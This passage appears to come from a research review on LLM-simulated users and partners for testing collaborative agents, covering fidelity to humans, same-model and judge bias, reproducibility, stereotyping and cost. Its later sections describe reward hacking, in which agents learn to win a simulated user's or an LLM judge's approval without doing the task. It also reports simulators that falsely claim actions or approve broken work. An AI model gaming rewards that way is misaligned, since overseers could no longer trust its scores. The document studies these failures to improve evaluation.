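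The choice of simulating model also changed the results. The same GPT-4o agent had a success rate across all 115 retail tasks of 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer were in between. Someone who updates the simulator between two tests could mistake a 9-point difference for a real improvement in the agent.

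The failures had different causes, too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 49% | 24% |
| Customer | 40% | 62% |
| Both | 2% | 11% |
| Something else | 9% | 2% |

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it cope with people who misunderstand or leave something out. However, the human participants were acting out written instructions about someone else's order. A real customer is less likely to forget which lamp they wanted, but may start out less clear about what they want. This role-playing may explain some of the gap between simulated and human scores in both τ-bench studies.

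Both studies tested only one agent with people, so they measure score fidelity but not ranking fidelity. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also paired five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the order of the simulators stayed much the same. This shows that the index is fairly stable, but they didn't test the second agent with people, so we don't know whether the simulators would rank the two agents correctly.

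### Personality mattered more in simulation

Benchmarks such as *CollabBench* vary their simulated partners mainly by personality. *CollabBench*'s user study did not test these simulated players against people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, published in April 2026, compares 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of 290 people in situations where the AI and the person want partly different things. It suggests that personality may have too much influence in benchmarks like *CollabBench*.

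In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates a salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI has a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product doesn't suit the customer. GPT-4o played both sides in the simulations. The simulated people covered all four combinations of high or low extraversion and high or low agreeableness. The researchers also varied five features of the AI, including its warmth, expertise and transparency (whether the other side could see some of its reasoning).

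In the simulated job negotiations, personality had the strongest effects. Agreeable candidates were warmer but got worse deals, and the AI's features had little influence. With real people, the AI's features mattered most, especially transparency, and personality mattered less. A benchmark that exaggerates personality in this way could reward an agent for adapting to character types when people would care more about whether they can see its reasoning.

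Transparency even had opposite effects with simulated customers and real people in the scenario with the unsuitable product. A language model that judged the conversations rated the AI as less truthful when simulated customers could see its reasoning, but as more truthful when people could. The people themselves found the transparent AI less truthful, perhaps because they could see it considering whether to mislead them.

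The comparison has several weaknesses. Of the 290 participants, 265 counted as high in agreeableness, so the human study had little chance of detecting an effect of that trait. Extraversion was split much more evenly, with 118 people high and 172 low, yet its effects were also weaker with people than in the simulated negotiations. But the simulated people had only extreme personalities, which would make any effect look larger. The method estimates the strength of each effect without testing whether it is statistically significant, and all the simulations used one family of models.

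### Newer tests of simulators

Some more recent simulators are hard to tell apart from people. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, four judges tried to pick the real user from pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. But a simulated user can sound like a real programmer and still accept code that the programmer would have rejected, so this result doesn't establish that agents would get the same scores with real users.

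Simulated shoppers can match real people on one measure but not on another. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people shopping with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave a language model each person's profile and had it shop in their place. The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the people and largely agreed with them on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement), but only about 2% of the pairs of real and simulated shoppers chose the same product. The F1 score may also be less impressive than it looks, because a simulated shopper that always bought something would score 0.9 if people bought something in 82% of sessions.

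A benchmark can get an assistant's average results right even when simulated shoppers choose differently from the particular people they represent, as long as the errors about individuals cancel out. These errors matter more when the benchmark is meant to test how well an assistant adapts to a specific person.

Special training may work better than the τ-bench results suggest. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on mathematics or documents and then rated them. Specially trained simulators matched the people's ratings more closely than models that were only prompted, at every model size tested. However, the simulators were rating existing conversations, which is easier than holding a realistic one. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests the two tasks separately. GPT-4o ranks four AI models from a person's transcripts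 in one condition and from its own conversations with the models in the other. This design can show whether a wrong ranking comes from poor judgement or from unrealistic conversation.

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the User-Sim Index) asked whether existing checks on simulators can detect a bad one. They used GPT-5.6 Terra to simulate people working with agents on software and documents, and introduced ten faults one at a time. For example, they told the simulated user to approve broken work, pursue a different goal, or favour one agent and excuse its mistakes. They then tested whether each set of measures gave the faulty simulator a lower score.

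Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected five or six of the ten faults. The behavioural measures in the User-Sim Index, from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none. That result is a little unfair to the index, which was built for customer service. The comparison also left out its parts on success rates and survey ratings, which might have exposed a simulated user who approves broken work. Still, the result shows that a simulator can talk like a person on average while giving feedback that makes a test useless.

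Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten planted faults, although they also chose the faults. One result shows that two errors can hide each other. GPT-5.6 Terra normally kept conversations going longer than real users did, so when the researchers planted a fault that cut its sessions short, the sessions came closer to the human length and some fidelity scores rose.

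### Broad comparison first, then people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and for broad comparisons of many models. A team with 20 versions of an agent can use a simulator to find the ones that fail constantly, and repeat the test after every change. The PARTNR results partly support this, since the large-model robot slowed its partner down both in simulation and with real people. But on the harder tasks, the robot that led by 12 points in simulation was the wrong choice for real people, so even a fairly large lead is unreliable when people and simulated partners respond differently to something like a slow robot.

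They therefore propose a second stage, in which people complete a subset of the tasks. The subset should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. The researchers should then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. They also recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another.

How small the human sample can be depends on how similar the agents are. Suppose two agents each succeed with about 64% of people, and n people work with each of them. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

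$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.36}{n}}$$

With 100 conversations per agent, the standard error of the difference between two agents is 6.8 points, so a difference would have to be about 14 points to exceed two standard errors. For a 5-point difference to do so, each agent would need about 740 conversations. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce these numbers somewhat. A small study with people can therefore show that one agent is much better, or that a large lead in simulation has disappeared, but it can't show which of two similar agents is better.

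The human results can also correct the simulated scores. If people complete m of the tasks, with hᵢ as the result with a person on task i and sᵢ as the simulated result on the same task, an estimate of the score with people on the whole benchmark is

$$\hat{J}_{\text{people}} = J_{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h_i - s_i)$$

In an invented example, robot A scores 80% in simulation and robot B scores 74%. On the tasks that people also complete, A scores 14 points lower with people than in simulation, and B scores 4 points lower. Subtracting these gaps gives corrected scores of 66% for A and 70% for B, which reverses their order. The corrected scores are more precise than the human results alone only if the simulator predicts reasonably well which tasks will go wrong with people. Otherwise, subtracting the simulator's results adds noise.

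The design of the human study matters as much as its size. The researchers should choose tasks at random within each level of difficulty and rerun the simulation on those tasks, to avoid the bias in the calibration example. People and simulated partners should get the same number of attempts, and the timing should include the robot's computing time. The participants should also include the kinds of people who will use the agent. The simulated customers' average success rate would have looked almost exactly right if the sample had included only speakers of Standard American English.

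## Risks that come with LLM control, and ways to limit them

Researchers have measured some of the risks of letting a language model control the partner, such as simulated customers abandoning their goal. The claim that the model may stereotype disabled people is so far supported mainly by argument.

### The same model on both sides

In *CollabBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 controls the simulated partners, filtered their profiles, and rates how considerate the tested agents are. It is also one of the tested agents. A partner and an agent that run on the same model may share patterns of behavior that people don't have.

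In an invented example, an agent and its partner can't talk, and each has to search either the kitchen or the bathroom. The agent picks the kitchen 90% of the time. A partner run by the same model also does, but a human partner picks it only 30% of the time.

| What the task requires | Success with same-model partner | Success with human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Searching different rooms | 18% | 66% |
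| Meeting in the same room | 82% | 34% |

A habit shared by the agent and its simulated partner makes the agent look too bad at tasks that require different choices and too good at tasks that reward matching ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tended to choose the same action in simple games, which helped when matching paid off and hurt when the players had to choose differently.

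*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions with many acceptable answers, where the aim was to match another player's answer. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less. People often chose something culturally familiar, while the models relied more on cues such as the order of the options. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a randomly ordered list. In a benchmark that gives both players a list of possible actions, the order of the list could cause two copies of a model to coordinate or collide.

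Sharing a model doesn't guarantee good teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes, both alone and with a copy of themselves. When paired, each copy saw about half of the maze, and the two had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one put the row first in its coordinates and the other put the column first, so they misread each other's wall locations.

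Teams of different LLMs don't always do badly. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi, and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. Teams that combined the two models scored in between, which suggests that playing with copies brought no large bonus.

Results from an agent playing with copies of itself may not hold for other partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models always cooperated with their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when they played a smaller model that defected, both sides ended up defecting. An agent may also treat a partner differently because the partner seems similar to it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar their partner is can lead them to cooperate, and that models tend to see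 another model's reasoning as very similar to their own.

A benchmark can measure the effect by testing two models in both roles. If J(A, B) is the score when model A is the tested agent and model B plays the partner, the advantage of sharing a model is

$$\text{Premium} = \frac{J(A,A) + J(B,B) - J(A,B) - J(B,A)}{2}$$

The subtraction cancels any general differences in the agents' skill and in how easy the partners are. In HAS-BENCH, the GPT-4.1 agent led the Claude Sonnet 4 agent by 5 points when GPT-4.1 played the person and by 18 when Claude Sonnet 4 did, so the premium is (5 − 18)/2, or −6.5 points. The pairs that shared a model did slightly worse, but with only 60 tasks the standard error is about 6 points, so this could easily be chance.

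*CollabBench* doesn't report such a test. Its researchers did replace the model that played the partners, but DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have remained the tested agent.

### Models that rate their own work

Using the same model as the judge adds a separate risk of bias. Earlier research, summarised in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), found that models can recognise and favour their own writing. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests confused bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better.

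The *CollabBench* ratings show no consistent self-preference. In the household game, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated itself below both GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-72B on helpfulness, trust and empathy, in both positions. In Overcooked, it rated itself highest in five of the six comparisons. It may have been the more considerate partner in that game, and having a second model rate the same games would help show whether it was. On a sample of household games, DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 with people's, which is reassuring about the ratings in general but doesn't show whether the judge is equally strict with every agent.

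Using a different model family for each role prevents a model from favouring its own work, but a sample of human ratings is still necessary because the families may share preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, similarly argues that a judge favours text that fits its own learned patterns, whoever wrote it.

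Keeping the agent and the partner in different model families is also difficult when a benchmark tests agents from every major developer, because some agent will always share a family with the partner. Giving each agent a different partner would make the scores hard to compare. A better design is to test every agent with partners from at least two families and publish a separate score for each family.

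*Lost in Simulation*, by contrast, suggests that results may be more stable when the agent and the simulated user run on similar models. Even if that is true, the results may not be accurate, because two models with the same habits could produce the same wrong score every time.

### Results that nobody can rerun

Many models run only on their developer's computers. If the developer changes or withdraws the model, a benchmark that uses it can no longer provide the same simulated partner. Even an unchanged model's output is usually partly random, so the same test can produce different results each time.

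More runs will average out the randomness, but they won't correct for a change in the model that simulates the user. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent scored between 0.644 and 0.796 depending on which model played the user. Some benchmarks are much less sensitive to this change. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's two main scores had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points across simulating models.

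Randomness does not necessarily change a ranking. *PSI-Bench* (2026) ranks simulators of patients with depression by how closely they resemble real patients. A second run with identical settings produced the same ranking, and changing the model that played the counsellor moved closely scored simulators by at most two places.

The simplest protection is to use a model with published weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can store a copy, along with the exact prompts, the sampling settings and the code that describes the game. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Llama model that PARTNR uses have published weights. Keeping an old partner may not make the simulation much less realistic, since Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

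### Strategies frozen as code

A more thorough solution is to have a language model write the partner's whole strategy in advance, then turn it into an ordinary program. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) did this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing.

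They asked GPT-4o for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, then had it rewrite each one in Python. They used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt explained the game and asked for a strategy. The "refine" prompt added a step in which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy. The "prose" prompt first asked for a strategy for a story with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and then had the model adapt it to the game. Each kind of prompt produced 25 strategies of each type, and those 75 played one another.

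The table shows the average points per round for the first player in each pairing.

| Player and opponent | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.65 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.82 |
| Neutral against neutral | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.93 |

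The neutral strategies scored almost the same as the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tends to cooperate even when asked to be neutral, and they suspect that training to match human values causes this. A designer who asked for a neutral partner would therefore have got one that tended to cooperate.

The prompt's style also changed which strategy was best. With the default prompt, aggression earned more than cooperation against an aggressive opponent (1.81 versus 1.55), but with the other two prompts it earned less. A researcher who used only one prompt could have mistaken an effect of its wording for a property of the game.

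These biases are specific to a particular model, so a designer can't assume that the next model will share them. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that all the newer models it tested defected throughout in social dilemmas that had no added mechanism to sustain cooperation. This doesn't directly contradict the findings from repeated games, because repetition gives players a reason to cooperate.

Freezing a strategy keeps its bias constant and lets people inspect it, but doesn't remove the bias. A researcher can read the program, test it against known opponents and reject it before the benchmark begins. Willis and colleagues also chose this method because models that pick one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying the model's last move. Many of the strategies included code to detect such patterns.

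The method would be harder to use in a kitchen or a house, which present far more situations than a two-move game. A frozen partner would have no good response to events its script didn't cover, and it couldn't hold an open conversation. It would still be a scripted partner, although a model can write dozens of scripts for much less than an expert would charge. The scripts would probably vary in quality, so designers would need to test each one. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), the longer version of the study, found considerable differences in performance between strategies of the same type.

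### Partners that drop their role

An LLM playing a customer or a tired cook tends to slip back into the role of a helpful assistant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users wrote long, polite explanations even when told to speak as someone else. The usual remedies are more detailed profiles and training on real users' messages. The paper argues that these remedies leave unexplained how the model drifts back, and looks for the cause in the model's internal representations.

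*UserProxyBench* measures how such lapses affect the tested agent. When the simulated user strayed from its assigned goal, the agent's success rate was 52 percentage points lower than in other episodes, though part of that difference may arise because users stray more often in difficult tasks. The most common lapse, giving away information too early, lowered the success rate by only 4 points, so a benchmark that records only the agent's success would barely reveal it.

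In the telephone-support tasks, the agent's success rate was 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But Claude scored 0.474 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.737 on a separate measure of how well they played that role.

Early disclosure would be a serious problem in CHAIC, where the helper is supposed to work out what its partner wants. If the partner announced its whole list of objects in its first message, the helper would no longer have to work this out, and its score would probably rise. This doesn't happen in CHAIC because the agents can't speak. If a designer added messages, the program could reveal the list to the partner one object at a time, but the partner then couldn't plan an efficient trip.

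Simulated users can also claim to have done things they haven't. In one *UserProxyBench* episode, a customer played by Gemma-26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed. Ordinary code can catch this by comparing each message with the record of actions. It should probably flag false statements without blocking them, because real customers sometimes make the same mistake.

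Code can enforce physical limits more strictly. CHAIC's simulator already determines whether an attempt beyond the partner's reach succeeds. If a language model didn't account for its character's wheelchair and tried to reach the top shelf, the attempt would usually fail. The character also couldn't drive through a couch, whatever the model wrote.

Letting a language model simulate the surroundings as well would remove this safeguard. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents in workplaces simulated by a language model. The same agent took the same steps with two different simulators and got different results. GPT-5.2 performed best as an agent but worst as a simulator. Agents completed an average of 29.3% of tasks in its simulated workplaces, compared with 67.9% in Gemini Flash's.

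An LLM-controlled partner may not deal with its limits as a person would, even when the benchmark enforces them. One model might keep reaching for an apple on a high shelf, which gives the helper plenty of evidence about the partner's reach. Another might read the limit in its prompt and never try, so the helper gets much less evidence. The difficulty of the test would then depend on how each model treats one sentence in the prompt. Designers should at least count how often each simulating model attempts actions its limits rule out, and ideally compare this with the behaviour of people who have the same limitation.

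### Stereotyped partners

If a prompt says only that a character uses a wheelchair, the model has to invent the rest and may draw on stereotypes, for example by making every wheelchair user passive, grateful or sad. A helper that takes over every task would then do well in the test, even though it would annoy many real wheelchair users.

Findings about personality and dialect make it plausible that LLM-controlled partners would portray disability in stereotyped ways, but they don't measure this directly. Xiao and colleagues found that models that followed their personality profiles closely also exaggerated them. Simulated customers predicted results better for speakers of Standard American English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments and users, describes such differences between groups as a question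 of fairness.

CHAIC's scripted partners have no personality to stereotype, because they all follow the same rules regardless of their bodies. But they try for objects out of reach, which is unflattering to the people they represent, who know their own limits. In the dataset's documentation, Du and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether anything about the dataset could lead to harms such as stereotyping. They would need to reconsider that answer if a language model controlled the partners.

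An experiment could show how much a model changes a character because of a disability. Researchers would run the same profile with and without a sentence saying that the character uses a wheelchair, in a task where everything is within easy reach and nothing blocks the way. Suppose the character asks for help in 10% of turns without the sentence and 40% with it. The task gives no physical reason for the difference, so it comes from the model's associations with wheelchair users. Some differences might be realistic, since people who often need help may have different habits. Only a comparison with real wheelchair users can show which ones are.

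Designers can also combine each body with each profile, so that disability isn't always paired with the same personality. Five bodies and six profiles would make 30 partners, including an impatient wheelchair user and an unimpaired adult who likes being helped.

The most direct remedy is to work with the people portrayed. Wheelchair users could write profiles, control the partner in some test games, and review recordings for behaviour they find implausible or insulting. Several people should take part, because one person's habits are no more representative than one script. Du and colleagues cite research in which robot designers worked with older adults with depression, but only the researchers took part in creating CHAIC's data, and they report no ethical review.

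### Agents that learn the simulator's quirks

Training an agent with a simulated partner is riskier than only testing it with one, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the agent's score with that partner. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of simulated users who agree with an agent's mistakes. The agent can learn to win their approval without doing the task properly. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

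*CollabBench* requires partners without a clear plan to follow the agent's instructions. This rule creates a weakness of this kind, because an agent could learn to give orders constantly. The paper doesn't report that this happened, but its setup gives an agent no reason to avoid it.

They did try to prevent a different form of reward hacking, in which the agent sends many empty messages. In the household game, the agent earned an efficiency reward of

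$$R_e = e^{-0.025 \max(0,\ n - 40)}$$

where n is the number of steps. The reward is 1 for a game that takes 40 steps or fewer, and about 0.47 for one that takes 70. At each step, the agent also earned 0.01 for sending a message and up to 0.25 for behaviour that a language model judged considerate. The judge's scale has ten levels, so moving up one level is worth roughly 0.025, more than twice as much as sending a message. Empty messages therefore shouldn't pay if the judge penalises them.

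This makes the judge's approval more valuable than the messages, so an agent could learn to win that approval without learning what people like. The researchers acknowledge that more robust rewards are needed and that, even after training, the agent's communication and empathy were imperfect in games with people. Still, the 15 participants preferred the trained agent to the untrained one, so at least some of what it learned was useful with people.

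Removing the judge's reward had a worse effect. An agent trained only for efficiency finished the household game faster than the fully trained one (58 and 55 steps in the two positions), but it almost stopped communicating, as did the version trained with a partner that had no profile. A simulated partner keeps working even when the agent ignores it, while a person might complain or give up.

Developers can detect this kind of overfitting by testing the agent with partners that differ from those in training. The new partners should run on another model family and have profiles from a different source, because slightly altered training profiles may share the same quirks. If, for example, training raises an agent's success rate by 15 points with its training partner, 8 with a new simulated partner and 3 with people, most of the improvement is specific to the simulation. Keeping the test partners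 on a private server, as Dizdarević and colleagues do for Hanabi, makes it harder to train against them.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proposes another option, which is to train the simulated user as well, to bring it closer to real users. There is little evidence yet on how much the choice of simulator matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, from May 2026, describes itself as the first systematic study of how this choice affects a trained assistant's work with people.

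### Harmful output, cost and delay

Du and colleagues warn about malicious content from helpers, which could hurt or insult a person, and recommend checks before anyone uses them in the real world. An abusive simulated partner can insult only a program, so the direct danger is much smaller.

An LLM-controlled partner's output can cause harm if people have to read the transcripts or if developers use them to train other models. If the partner can send messages, it might also ask the helper to do something dangerous. That would be a useful test inside a simulator, but not with a real robot in the same room as people. Filtering out everything unpleasant would make the test less realistic, because real partners are sometimes rude or careless. It is safer to let partners misbehave in a closed simulation, label the recordings of that behavior, and keep them out of training data by default.

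The cost of LLM control depends on whether the partner is used for testing or training, and most laboratories can afford it for testing. In one of CHAIC's shopping logs, a helper began a new action about every 71 frames. At that rate, a partner would make about 3,800 decisions in one run of all 96 test episodes. If each decision took five seconds, LLM control would add a little over five hours, or less if several episodes ran at once. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated roughly 410 tokens (words or parts of words) per step as a tested agent in *CollabBench*'s household game. At that length per decision, the partner's model would generate about 1.6 million tokens. Reading the prompts would add to the cost.

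Training requires many more decisions. *CollabBench* ran 32 games at a time, each with up to 150 steps, so one round could require up to 4,800 decisions from the partner and as many ratings from the judge. *CollabBench* describes the training time as substantial in Overcooked, where the players act often.

The LLM's response time can also distort the results. If the simulation pauses while the LLM chooses the partner's next action, the helper never has to cope with waiting. If it doesn't pause, a slow LLM will make the partner look hesitant regardless of its profile. Designers can avoid this by giving each decision a fixed length in simulated time, based on how long people take rather than how long the LLM takes.
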